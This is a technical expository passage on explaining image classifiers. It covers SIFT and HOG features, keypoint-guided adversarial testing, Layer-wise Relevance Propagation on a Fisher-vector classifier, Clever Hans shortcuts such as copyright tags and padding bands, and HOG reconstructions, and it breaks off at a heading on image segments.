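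This design avoids the problems that changes in brightness and contrast cause for pixels. Adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the differences between them, so the descriptor stays the same. Doubling the contrast doubles every gradient, but scaling the list to length one cancels the change. However, because the descriptor stays the same, it can't explain why the output of the two-pixel edge detector f = x₁ − x₂ doubles when the contrast doubles.

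Contrast still affects which keypoints SIFT detects. Halving the contrast reduces a blob's D from 0.05 to 0.025, which is below the threshold, so a hazy copy of a photograph yields fewer keypoints.

SIFT loses information even though its description can contain more numbers than the image has pixels. Lowe's 536 keypoints have descriptors with 68,608 numbers in total, while the photograph has 44,037 pixels. This happens because SIFT describes some areas many times over and others not at all, and each descriptor blurs the exact positions of the gradients it records. A gradient can move by up to four sample points and still count towards the same cell.

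Trying to rebuild an image from its descriptors is a good way to see what they leave out. In 2011, Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez did this in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors* to warn about privacy, because photo owners might give descriptors to a search service believing that the pictures themselves stayed secret. Their program received each descriptor along with the position, size and shape of its region. Many patches share one descriptor, so the program could not compute the original patch. It searched 6.8 million descriptors from 1,491 holiday photographs for the closest match, took the matching patch, stretched it to fit and blended it with its neighbours. It filled areas without regions by smooth interpolation.

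The reconstructions were rough but recognisable. Famous monuments were easy to identify, and buildings and text came out better than plants and people. Cars were visible, but not their makes. The program reconstructed a black-and-white photograph in colour, and the dominant colour depended on which photographs were available to it. More than 100 regions overlapped at some pixels, while smooth areas had none. Pictures with fewer than about 100 regions came out badly, and the program could not restore clouds.

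The reconstructions also make the descriptors seem more informative than they are, because the borrowed patches supply colour and fine texture that SIFT never recorded. The flaws were more obvious when the program had only 12 photographs to borrow from. Weinzaepfel and colleagues found their regions with a different detector from Lowe's, so standard SIFT would not cover exactly the same parts of the image. It would still lack colour and absolute contrast, because the descriptor does not record them.

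Suppose a network recognises birds partly by the blue sky behind them. SIFT records neither smooth areas nor colour, so an explanation that uses only SIFT descriptors cannot account for the sky. It is therefore subject to the error floor that applies to any lossy features the model does not share.

### Turning keypoints into a saliency map

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided part of this problem by using keypoints only to choose locations. They wanted to know how small a change could turn an image into an adversarial example, an altered image that a classifier mislabels. Their method has access only to the network's outputs, so it needs some other guide to which pixels to try first.

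They built the guide from three properties of each keypoint: its position c, its size s and its response strength r, which measures how strongly SIFT detected it. They placed a bell curve at every keypoint and combined the curves into a map. The value at pixel p is

S(p) = Σᵢ φᵢ × exp(−|p − cᵢ|² / 2sᵢ²) / (2πsᵢ²)

where φᵢ is the response of keypoint i divided by the total response of all keypoints. (The formula in the paper multiplies the curves together, which is probably a slip. The text calls the map a mixture, and the method picks a keypoint first and then a pixel from that keypoint's curve, which is equivalent to the sum.)

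The formula makes small features brighter on the map than large ones with the same response. If a coat button of size 2 and a car wheel of size 8 have equal responses and lie in different parts of a picture, each receives the same total weight, but the wheel's weight is spread over an area 16 times as large. The centre of the button is therefore 16 times as bright as the centre of the wheel, although nothing about the network justifies this difference.

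During a test, the program alters pixels near the keypoints and checks the network's output. It then shifts the search towards keypoints where changes had more effect. Wicker and colleagues ran it for up to a minute per image on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 1,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared it with direct optimisation, which uses the network's internals to search for the smallest change, and with two versions of a method that chooses pixels by a saliency map made from the network's own gradients. These are the average numbers of input values that each method changed, so a lower number means a smaller change:

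| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation | 8.5 | 5.8 (pixels) |
| Search guided by SIFT keypoints | 14.1 | 9 |
| Network's gradients, version F | 17 | 25 |
| Network's gradients, version Z | 20 | 20 |

An MNIST image has 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so all of these changes are small. The search needed fewer changes than a method that used the network's gradients, even though it had no access to them.

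However, the comparison has two weaknesses. Wicker and colleagues ran only their own method and took the other figures from an earlier paper, whose networks came from separate training runs. Also, direct optimisation's 5.8 on CIFAR-10 counts pixels, each with three colour values, whereas the other CIFAR-10 figures count single values. Direct optimisation therefore changed between 5.8 and 17.4 single values. The keypoint search's 9 falls inside that range, so the order of the two methods on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, although Wicker and colleagues concede first place to direct optimisation. The second problem doesn't arise on MNIST, because its images are grey.

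A larger gap is that the table has no row for the same search with a random starting map. Wicker and colleagues write that their search would learn which regions matter even from a random start, only more slowly. The search therefore accounts for some of the performance in the table, and without that row we can't tell how much SIFT contributes.

The number of changed values is also a poor measure of fidelity. Wicker and colleagues point out that a few white pixels can imitate a structure that isn't in the picture. The altered pixels then show where the network is easy to mislead, which may not be near the evidence for its original answer.

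### Saliency of an image and saliency for a model

The starting map in this method depends only on the image. For a given photograph, the map is the same for a network that sorts by animal and one that sorts by time of day, and for the classes "cow" and "grass" within one network. It shows where the image has structure, but finding out whether that structure affects the output requires testing the network.

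Wicker and colleagues write that it would be unwise to assume that SIFT and every network detect the same features, and they give this as their reason for updating the map during the search. When they steered the search for one picture towards the labels "crane", "fountain", "castle" and "bell", the network's outputs made the updated maps differ from each other, though only subtly.

The two-pixel models illustrate the gap. Let the edge strength, |x₁ − x₂|, stand in for a keypoint's response. Whichever model we are explaining, it is 1 for the image (3, 2) and 0 for the flat image (3, 3), which therefore has nothing to mark. The edge detector f also gives 0 for the flat image, but the brightness meter s = x₁ + x₂ gives 6, more than the 5 it gave for (3, 2). A map of image structure therefore happens to suit the edge detector but is useless for explaining the brightness meter.

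A map computed without the network can still serve as a control, like the edge filter in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. If a network's saliency map closely resembles the keypoint map of the same image, the resemblance may come from the image alone, and a reader would need a test before concluding anything about the network.

Covering a keypoint's region and recording how the network's output changes gives a real attribution, but keypoint regions overlap. Suppose five of them include a dog's eye, and covering any one lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.3. The five scores add up to 1.5, although a probability cannot fall by more than 1. SHAP would divide the credit properly among the regions, but it requires many more runs of the network. Even then, smooth areas outside every region would receive no score.

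### Do people look at keypoints?

Wicker and colleagues justify their map partly by calling SIFT "a reasonable proxy for human perception". If that were true, the map might at least show where a person would look for evidence.

People take in a scene through a series of fixations, or brief pauses of the eye, and Kienzle (2006), in *Learning an Interest Operator from Human Eye Movements*, lists this among the original motivations for programs that pick out interesting points. Lowe also drew on biology for the SIFT descriptor. Some cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to a gradient in a particular direction but tolerate small shifts in position, and the descriptor's regions of 4 by 4 samples allow similar shifts. Lowe cites an experiment in which a model of such cells raised recognition accuracy from 35% to 94% for objects rotated by 20 degrees. However, this supports the descriptor,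 which Wicker and colleagues did not use. Their map uses only the position, size and response strength of keypoints, so it needs evidence about where keypoints fall.

Eye-tracking studies provide some, with mixed results. Dave, Dubey and Ghanem (2012), in *Do humans fixate on interest points?*, compared the points from SIFT and similar detectors with fixations on 1,003 images and found only a weak correlation. Kinnunen, Laine-Hernandez and Oittinen (2013), in *Evaluating local feature detectors in salient region detection*, objected that this work had treated each keypoint as a dot and ignored its size. They counted how many keypoint regions covered each pixel, which is closer to the map that Wicker and colleagues later used, and tested how well the count predicted fixations. Their viewers looked freely at 100 photographs for three seconds each, or at 100 abstract and surreal images for five.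 A higher score means better prediction:

| Predictor of fixations | Photographs | Abstract and surreal images |
|---|---|---|
| Other viewers | 0.890 | 0.776 |
| Model trained on eye movements | 0.822 | 0.709 |
| Closeness to the centre | 0.784 | 0.687 |
| SIFT keypoint regions | 0.757 | 0.688 |

SIFT did clearly better than chance, but on photographs it did worse than assuming that people look near the middle, whatever the picture shows. On the abstract images, the two did about equally well. Kinnunen and colleagues make a good case for including the size of the regions, but their figures support only a modest version of the claim about human perception.

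Free viewing may also be the wrong comparison for a classifier, because deciding whether a photograph shows a cow is a task. Kinnunen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which detectors like SIFT failed to predict where people looked when they had a task, such as counting the people in a scene or finding the cups.

### Pointing at a keypoint and reading a histogram

Lee and Wagstaff (2019), in *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, doubted that SIFT maps were even readable, a lower standard than matching human gaze. They wanted a program to search large image collections, such as pictures from a Mars rover, for images with new content and show what was new in each. The program modelled the images it had already selected, picked the image that the model reconstructed worst, and used the residual as the explanation.

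Lee and Wagstaff tried this with pixels, SIFT and features from inside a network. For SIFT, they sorted the keypoints of all the images by similarity into between 3 and 20 groups, called visual words, and counted how many keypoints from each group an image had. Each image became a short histogram, and the residual became a list of differences in counts. For example, an image might have 40 keypoints from group 3 when the model predicted 25. Lee and Wagstaff concluded that SIFT gave no interpretable explanations, because these differences don't naturally correspond to anything in the picture.

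The two groups of researchers used different halves of SIFT, so this need not contradict the case for SIFT as a readable alternative to pixels. Wicker and colleagues kept the positions of the keypoints without the descriptors, while Lee and Wagstaff kept a summary of the descriptors without the positions. A person can point at a keypoint because it is a circle on the picture, around a cat's ear or a door handle, for example, but a count of descriptors has no location in the picture. Fisher vectors, a more detailed summary of all the descriptors in an image, have the same problem.

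Recording where each keypoint came from would help, because a program could then highlight the 40 keypoints in group 3. But with at most 20 groups for the whole collection, each group would probably mix many kinds of pattern, so the highlighted points might have little in common that a person could name.

The features from inside the network were no easier to read as numbers, so Lee and Wagstaff trained a second network to turn them back into pictures. Weinzaepfel and colleagues had already done something similar for SIFT, but their method needed the position and shape of every region, which a histogram doesn't contain.

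A SIFT histogram can capture useful information even though people can't read it. On a random mixture of 20 kinds of object, the search for new classes scored 64.8 with SIFT, 81.2 with pixels and 83.1 when it picked images at random, where 100 is perfect. On a collection of ten mostly yellow classes, including lemons, daisies and school buses, SIFT scored 89.5, pixels 61.3 and random picking 79.2. This is probably because the yellow objects differed little in colour, so the shapes and textures that SIFT records mattered more. The SIFT scores are somewhat inflated, since Lee and Wagstaff tried six numbers of groups and reported the best result each time. The best network features scored above 93 on both collections.

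Even a keypoint with a known position is easy to misread. Wicker and colleagues also tested a network that decides whether a traffic light is red or green. A keypoint on the lit lamp looks like a red light to a viewer, but its size, strength and descriptor contain no colour information. The viewer might conclude that SIFT marked the lamp because it is red, but SIFT would mark a green lamp of the same brightness just as strongly. People interpret the keypoint using the whole picture behind it, including information that SIFT leaves out.

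### Keypoints in newer networks

Later researchers have used keypoints to study a network's internal behaviour. *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examines vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and let every patch draw on information from the others. An attention weight is the amount one patch draws from another. Wu and colleagues counted the keypoints in each patch and asked whether patches with keypoints attended mainly to each other.

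For each patch, they listed the others that received more than a set level of attention. They then computed

θ = K / (N + K)

where K is the total number of keypoints in the listed patches and N is the number of listed patches without any. In a network with 24 layers, θ rose quickly after the first layers for patches that contained keypoints, and became much higher than for patches without them. It dipped slightly towards the end.

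The value of θ means little on its own. Suppose a patch attends equally to 256 others, half with five keypoints each and half with none. K is 640 and N is 128, so θ is 0.83 even though the attention shows no preference. The difference in θ between patches with keypoints and patches without them is better evidence, because the formula treats both alike. But that difference could have a simpler cause. Keypoints cluster on objects, so a preference for nearby patches would also make keypoint patches attend to each other.

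Wu and colleagues then tested how hiding patches affects a network's accuracy. They averaged θ over the attention units in a layer and hid patches in order of this score. When they hid the highest-scoring patches first, accuracy collapsed once between 10% and 20% of the image was missing. Hiding the lowest-scoring 40% instead lowered accuracy only from 81.34% to 81.06%, and hiding just the lowest-scoring 5% raised it to 82.73%. So the ranking does give information about which patches the network's accuracy depends on. But θ combines keypoint counts with the network's own attention, so the test doesn't show how well the counts would do alone.

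Researchers disagree about how much meaning a keypoint carries. Wu and colleagues describe keypoints as rich in semantic information, and support this with a photograph in which most of them fall on a cat. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) write in *SIFT-Graph* that SIFT lacks semantic richness. The second description fits the algorithm better, because SIFT finds blobs, whatever they belong to. In a photograph of a cat on a plain sofa, most of the blobs are on the cat, but if the cat were on a patterned carpet, many keypoints would fall on the carpet.

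The classifier built by He and colleagues instead takes keypoints as an input. It represents each keypoint by 133 numbers (its descriptor, two coordinates, orientation, size and response strength) and links it to its five nearest neighbours. A network designed for graphs turns the linked keypoints into 128 numbers, and an ordinary image network produces another 128 from the pixels. A final stage uses both sets to choose a label.

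The aim was to resist adversarial changes too small for a person to notice. On CIFAR-10, adding the graph to a vision transformer lowered its accuracy on normal images from 97.9% to 96.8%, but raised its accuracy at one strength of attack from 4.1% to 41.1%. The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on normal images fell from 89.9% to 84.7% and the version with the graph did worse than the original under the weakest attack. He and colleagues acknowledge that SIFT loses significant information and that their system is less effective against changes that visibly alter structure.

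Part of the gain may come from the type of attack used. The attack follows the gradient of the output back to the pixels, but SIFT selects keypoints by comparisons and thresholds, which have no useful gradient. Unless the attacker finds a way around this, the attack affects the label mainly through the image network.

Gradient-based saliency maps would have the same limitation, because a pixel's score would include its effect through the image network but not its effect on which keypoints are detected. Scores for the keypoints themselves would be better justified than in the earlier studies, because this classifier does use their 133 numbers in its computation.

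## A classifier built on SIFT compared with a deep network

Scores for SIFT features are easiest to justify when the classifier takes only those features as input. The error floor for lossy features then disappears, and the scores can account for the classifier's whole output.

Many leading image classifiers worked this way before deep networks replaced them. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared one of them with a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, but in many pictures the SIFT classifier was responding to a copyright tag.

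### From 69,000 descriptors to one vector

This classifier computes SIFT descriptors on a regular grid at four sizes instead of searching for keypoints, so smooth areas such as sky and water have descriptors too. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studies the same classifier and lists its settings. The classifier shrinks each photograph to at most 480 pixels on its longer side, converts it to grey, and reduces each descriptor from 128 numbers to the 80 combinations of those numbers that vary most in the training data.

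An average photograph yields about 69,000 descriptors, but the number varies, and a linear classifier needs a list of fixed length. A Fisher vector is such a list. To prepare for it, the program fits a Gaussian mixture, which is a set of 256 bell-shaped clusters, to descriptors from the training images. Cluster k has a centre μₖ, a spread σₖ and a share πₖ of the descriptors. The clusters form a vocabulary of typical patches, like the visual words that Lee and Wagstaff used, but the Fisher vector also records how the patches in an image differ from the typical ones. For a descriptor l, the main entries are

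Ψₖ(l) = γₖ(l) × (l − μₖ) / (σₖ√πₖ)

where γₖ(l) is the probability that l belongs to cluster k. Further entries record squared deviations. The program then averages each entry over all the descriptors in the image.

Suppose descriptors are single numbers and a cluster has a centre of 5 and a spread of 2. An image has descriptors 7, 9 and 5, which all clearly belong to this cluster. They lie 1, 2 and 0 spreads above the centre, so their average deviation is 1 spread (ignoring √πₖ). A histogram of visual words would record only that three descriptors belong to the cluster.

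The program computes one vector for the whole image, one for each of three strips and one for each quarter, then joins the eight into a single vector of roughly 330,000 numbers. It replaces each number with the square root of its absolute value, keeps the original sign, and scales the vector to length one. A linear classifier for each class then multiplies every entry by a learned weight and adds up the results.

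### Passing the score back to the image

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) retraces the computation to recover the positions that a Fisher vector mostly leaves out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a conservation rule. The output score passes backward one stage at a time, and the total stays the same at every stage:

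f(x) = sum over vector entries = sum over descriptors = sum over pixels

Conservation is completeness with a reference output of zero. LRP therefore explains a single prediction in three decompositions, and the user can choose which one to read.

The first stage is simple because the classifier is linear. Each vector entry receives its weight times its value, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant term. The next stage divides the relevance of each entry d, written R_d, among the descriptors in proportion to what they contributed:

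R_l = Σ_d R_d × m_d(l) / Σ_l′ m_d(l′)

Here m_d(l) is the contribution of descriptor l to entry d. Suppose an entry has a relevance of 6, and three descriptors contributed 2, 3 and −1 to it, a total of 4. They receive 6 × 2/4 = 3, 6 × 3/4 = 4.5 and 6 × (−1)/4 = −1.5, which add up to 6. The last descriptor has a negative score because its contribution reduced the total.

Conservation alone does not determine these scores. Dividing the 6 in proportion to the contributions' absolute values gives 2, 3 and 1, which also add up to 6, but the descriptor that counted against the result now appears to support it.

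The proportional rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the last contribution is −4.9 instead of −1, the total is 0.1, and the three scores become 120, 180 and −294. They still add up to 6, but an entry of modest importance would dominate the map. The usual remedy is to add a constant ε to the size of the total before dividing. With ε = 100, the scores shrink to about 0.12, 0.18 and −0.29, which add up to only 0.006, so almost all of the original relevance is lost. An entry whose contributions total 400 would keep 4.8 of its 6 units of relevance. The constant therefore favours entries to which the descriptors contributed strongly in one direction.

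Bach and colleagues tested the plain rule, the rule without signs and the stabilised rule on the Fisher vector classifier. Their deletion test replaced descriptors instead of pixels, because blurring a patch could make it look like sky or water and so favour "aeroplane" or "boat", while random colours would create strong edges. They drew the replacements from the Gaussian mixture and replaced 10,000 descriptors per image in batches of 100, starting with the highest-scoring ones. They ran the test five times on each of 5,774 correct detections. The stabilised rule with ε = 100 gave the best results, and they used it for their maps even though it breaks conservation.

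Replacing descriptors is a sensible way to avoid the difficulties of filling in pixels, but the altered set of descriptors may not correspond to any possible image. Neighbouring patches share many pixels, so their descriptors cannot change independently in a real photograph. The choice of ε also means that the scores no longer add up to the output, so a reader cannot use them to say that a tag supplied, for example, 60% of the evidence for "horse".

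### Why the map is no finer than a patch

The last stage moves from descriptors to pixels. A descriptor counts gradients over a whole patch and does not record which pixel produced which count, so LRP divides its relevance evenly over the patch:

R_p = Σ R_l / (number of pixels in the patch of l)

The sum covers every descriptor whose patch includes pixel p. The patches are 16 to 40 pixels wide. If a 16 by 16 pixel patch has a relevance of 8, each of its 256 pixels receives about 0.03, whether the evidence was a thin line on the left or a dot on the right.

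Overlapping patches can make the map look more precise than it is. Suppose a row of six pixels has two patches, one covering pixels 1 to 4 and the other pixels 3 to 6, and each patch has a relevance of 4 divided equally among its pixels. The pixel scores are then 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The peak at pixels 3 and 4 is narrower than either patch, but it appears only because the patches overlap there, and the evidence could have been at pixels 1 and 6.

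The deletion test does not check how LRP spreads descriptor scores over pixels, because it ranked the descriptors before that step. So there is some experimental support for the descriptor scores but none for the detail within a patch.

### Wool, water and a copyright tag

The benchmark measures performance by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't. The table gives the results that Bach and colleagues discuss in most detail, along with what the maps mainly highlighted:

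| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network | Fisher vector map | Deep network map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool, some grass | Outline of the sheep |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water | Boat |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Copyright tag | Horse and rider |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | | |

For boats, the Fisher vector map assigned most of the relevance to the water in the lower part of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that boats in front of the water often received negative scores, apparently because they hid the water. When they tested an image of a shipwreck on dry land, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane", while the wreck's outline still counted as evidence for a boat in the deep network.

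In many horse pictures, the relevance was concentrated in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing. The tag cannot explain the whole score of 80.45%, since most horse pictures don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used the hurdles at riding competitions.

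The sheep result needs more caution. Bach and colleagues conclude that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of wool and ignored the animal's exact shape. But descriptors along the edge of a sheep also record part of its outline, and LRP spreads their relevance over patches at least 16 pixels wide. Even if the classifier used the outline, the map would blur it into the nearby wool. The deep network's map doesn't have this limit, so the difference in resolution may explain part of the contrast between "texture" and "shape".

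### Measuring how much lies outside the object

To go beyond individual pictures, Bach and colleagues used the boxes that people had drawn around the objects in the benchmark. Their outside-inside relevance ratio is

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average relevance per pixel inside the box)

where only positive relevance counts. A high value means that the classifier drew heavily on the surroundings. Unlike a score for agreement with the boxes, the ratio does not treat relevance outside them as an error in the map, so it avoids the problem that Petsiuk and colleagues described.

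The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the deep network. Its ratios were highest for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water and sky. They were also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, probably because these objects share indoor scenes. They were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, since seeing a street does little to help tell these apart, and for sheep, because the wool is inside the bounding box.

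The deep network's ratios were lowest for aeroplanes, birds, sheep, dogs, cars, cats and television monitors. They were unusually high for chairs, dining tables and sofas. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that these objects appear together so often that the network learned to use one as evidence for another.

The ratio can miss a small shortcut. Suppose an image is divided into 100 equal blocks, 50 of them inside the box. A tag fills one block outside and scores 20, the other 49 blocks outside score 0, and each block inside scores 0.4. The average is 0.4 both inside and outside, so the ratio is 1, the same as for a map with equal scores everywhere, even though half of the relevance is on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues average only over pixels with positive scores, which gives the same map a ratio of 20/0.4 = 50. Neither version distinguishes relevance on a tag from relevance on a rider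 or the sky, so someone still has to look at the maps.

### Removing the tag and adding it elsewhere

The horse maps suggested a shortcut but could not confirm it alone. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues showed that a conspicuous mark can receive high scores even from a network that never learned to use it. Comparing two models on the same picture helps a little, because the tag is equally visible in both maps, but to confirm the shortcut the researchers needed to change the picture and record the output.

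When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's output and map hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". Across all the test photographs of horses, the Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of those with tags than of those without, while the deep network showed little difference.

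Bach and colleagues write that removing the tag completely changed the Fisher vector map, but Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the relevance on the tag vanished and the rest of the map stayed the same. Both accounts could be true if the program scales the colours of each map to its highest score. Removing a dominant tag would then brighten the rest of the map without changing the underlying scores. Either way, the change in the label is better evidence than the change in the map.

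The evidence about water is weaker. Bach and colleagues predict that the Fisher vector classifier would do much worse on boats away from water. They are probably right, but the shipwreck is only one example. A stronger test would place the same boats on water and on land. The claims about wool and outlines also need experiments, such as covering the wool with another texture while keeping the outline.

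### Differences other than the features

The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network differed in much more than their features, so comparing them is not enough to show that SIFT features lead to shortcuts and learned features don't. Bach and colleagues lean towards that conclusion when they write that the Fisher vector classifier makes up for its lack of depth by using context.

The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the training photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. The deep network had trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and then on PASCAL VOC 2012. ImageNet includes zebras, sorrel horses and several breeds of cat, so the network had already learned to recognise similar animals in pictures without these tags.

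The network also received colour images, but at about half the resolution. The researchers shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, padded it to a square and used the central 227 by 227 pixels for testing. This cut 14 or 15 pixels from each edge, which could remove part of a tag in the corner, and any remaining lettering would be small. The network may have ignored the tag partly because it was hard to detect. Bach and colleagues mention low resolution as a reason the network didn't use the texture of wool.

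Unlike the deep network, the Fisher vector classifier also divides the image into strips and quarters, which gives it separate weights for the bottom left quarter, where the tags were, and for the top quarters, where the sky usually is. Lapuschkin and colleagues name this division as a likely cause of the shortcuts, along with the small and uniform training set and the deep network's earlier training. Their explanation seems more convincing than lack of depth alone. To isolate the effect of the features, researchers would need to train both models on the same photographs at the same resolution.

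Lapuschkin and colleagues also used different versions of LRP to make the maps: the ε rule for the Fisher vector and, for the deep network, a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. These differences limit what the comparison can establish about SIFT. They don't weaken the evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, because that evidence comes from editing the pictures.

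### Stopping the backward pass earlier or later

The Fisher vector classifier's maps are coarse partly because of the choice of where to stop tracing the computation. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) changed this stopping point for both models.

For the Fisher vector classifier, they continued the pass inside the descriptor, dividing its relevance among its 80 numbers and then among the original 128 SIFT numbers. Each SIFT number belongs to one of the 16 cells in the patch, so they added up the relevance of the eight numbers for each cell and spread the total over that cell alone. This made the map 16 times finer by area. The smallest patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, and their cells measure 4 by 4. The map still can't go down to single pixels, because each SIFT number summarises a whole cell.

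For the deep network, they stopped propagating the relevance before the first layer and spread it evenly over the pixels that feed each unit, which gave a coarser map.

A coarse map shows which region mattered, and a fine one gives a better idea of the pattern within it. In a picture of a chair, the coarse map made it hard to tell whether the Fisher vector classifier used the chair or its surroundings, but the finer map showed that it mostly used the chair's structure. In a picture of a dog in snow, the classifier responded to the dog's eyes and also to black pebbles that looked like eyes. The deep network responded to an arrangement resembling a whole face, with a nose below the eyes.

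In the finer maps, Bach and colleagues observe that both models seemed to rely more on hard edges, such as the cutlery on a table, than on texture. This need not contradict the earlier result for sheep, which came from different pictures, but it is another reason to be cautious about attributing that result to the texture of wool.

However, a more detailed map is not necessarily more faithful. The extra steps needed another stabilising constant, and Bach and colleagues chose ε = 100 because the resulting maps looked best, which is a judgement of readability. They also did not repeat the deletion test to check whether the highlighted cells mattered more than others in the same patch.

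### Sorting maps to find shortcuts

Someone had to notice the bright corner in the horse maps, and few people will look through thousands of maps for each class. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the search with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). They named this kind of shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

SpRAy shrinks every map for a class to 20 by 20 values and links each map to those most similar to it. It then groups maps that have many links to each other and few to the rest. A person inspects a few maps from each group. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, SpRAy found four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles, tags in upright pictures and tags in wide pictures.

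The method also revealed a shortcut in the deep network. The researchers had padded photographs to a square by repeating the pixels at the edge. A photograph of an aeroplane in flight often has plain sky along its top and bottom, so the padding became a smooth blue band, and the network learned to treat such bands as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had examined maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. The outside-inside ratio didn't reveal it either, since the network's ratio for aeroplanes was among its lowest.

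They again confirmed the finding by changing the input. Every other way of making the aeroplane pictures square lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Padding with random noise lowered it most, and sky blue least. Adding a band of a suitable plain colour to pictures without aeroplanes raised the score. The deep network therefore still used a shortcut, although it did not rely on the tag.

SpRAy compares relevance maps position by position, so its results depend on where the relevance falls. The tags were easy to group because they were always near the same corner, but they still formed separate groups for upright and wide pictures. A logo that appeared in a different place in every photograph would probably be much harder to find this way. Grouping pictures by their most relevant descriptors might work better in that case, since a descriptor records a pattern instead of a position.

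### Turning gradient features back into pictures

A saliency map can locate the patch behind a mistake, but the patch may look nothing like the object that the classifier reported. This may be partly because the features discarded information. For example, a classifier whose only input is the edge strength |x₁ − x₂| must give (3, 2) and (2, 3) the same label, so if they belong to different classes, training cannot make it classify both correctly.

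Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013), in *HOGgles*, investigated this problem for detectors built on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). Like the closely related SIFT descriptor, HOG counts gradients by direction in small cells, but it covers the whole area in which a detector looks for an object. When one detector confidently reported a car in a patch of sea, they turned the patch's HOG features back into a picture to understand why.

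Their method uses two dictionaries, sets of patterns learned together from about a million image patches. Dictionary U contains small pictures, and dictionary V contains the matching HOG features. Given the HOG features y of a new patch, the program looks for a short list of weights α such that

Vα ≈ y

and then draws the picture Uα. In other words, it describes the features as a mixture of familiar ones and applies the same mixture to the corresponding pictures.

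The picture made from the sea patch looked like a car. Other false alarms also looked like the reported objects when drawn from their HOG features, including a bus that a detector had labelled a chair and cherries that it had labelled a person. HOG also evens out differences in contrast, so the reconstruction of a photograph of a man in a dark room showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that were invisible in the original.

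Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features were to blame for these false alarms, and that better training or more data would probably not remove them. To test how much HOG limits a detector, they asked people to do the detector's job. For each category they took about 5,000 patches that the detector had picked out, of which roughly a fifth were correct. Twenty-five people judged each reconstruction. These are the average precisions, where 1 is perfect:

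| Category | Detector using HOG | People viewing reconstructions | People viewing photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.58 | 0.78 | not tested |
| Car | 0.87 | 0.83 | not tested |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.69 | not tested |

The drop from 0.96 to 0.63 for chairs suggests that HOG discards a lot of useful information. Vondrick and colleagues also treat people as ideal learners, whose performance shows roughly how well any detector could do with HOG. But in their own results the detector beat people at finding other people and did slightly better on cars, which is evidence against this. For cats, people did much better than the detector from reconstructions of the same features, so a better learning method could have helped there.

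The reconstructions are also imperfect substitutes for the features. A method that took days per image recovered finer detail, so some of the loss came from the dictionaries and not from HOG. The dictionaries can also add information. A version trained on colour pictures often gave grass and sky their correct colours, which HOG does not explicitly record. The borrowed patches in the SIFT reconstructions by Weinzaepfel and colleagues cause the same problem.

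In a separate test, people sorted reconstructions into 20 categories, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. They were right 38.3% of the time with paired dictionaries and 28.2% with a method that averaged similar patches, even though the averaged pictures matched the original pixels more closely. With the standard diagram of HOG features, which draws the gradient directions as small strokes, they were right 19.1% of the time. Doctoral students in computer vision reached only 23.3% with the same diagram.

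A single reconstruction can also hide how many images fit the same features. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to produce several pictures from one description by penalising each new picture for resembling the earlier ones. For one photograph of a man, his head and a vertical edge behind him shifted slightly between pictures, because HOG does not record where in a cell a gradient lies.

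## Image segments: readable regions whose borders are chosen in advance

Dividing an image into segments keeps all of it, unlike SIFT and HOG, because every pixel belongs to a segment. A person can usually see what a segment contains, such as an ear, a wheel or a strip of sky. The network can also run on a picture with some segments hidden, so the scores come from its actual outputs. But someone has to choose the borders before knowing which parts of the image the network relies on.

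The usual segments are superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours. Simple Linear Iterative Clustering (SLIC), a common program for making them, starts with a grid of K centres. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. The distance combines colour and position:

D = √((d_c/w_c)² + (d_s/w_s)²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance across the image, and the constant w_s is the spacing of the grid. With 49 segments in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the centres start 32 pixels apart. The constant w_c sets how much colour counts. A small w_c makes the borders follow changes in colour closely, while a large one gives compact, almost square segments.

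### Switching segments on and off
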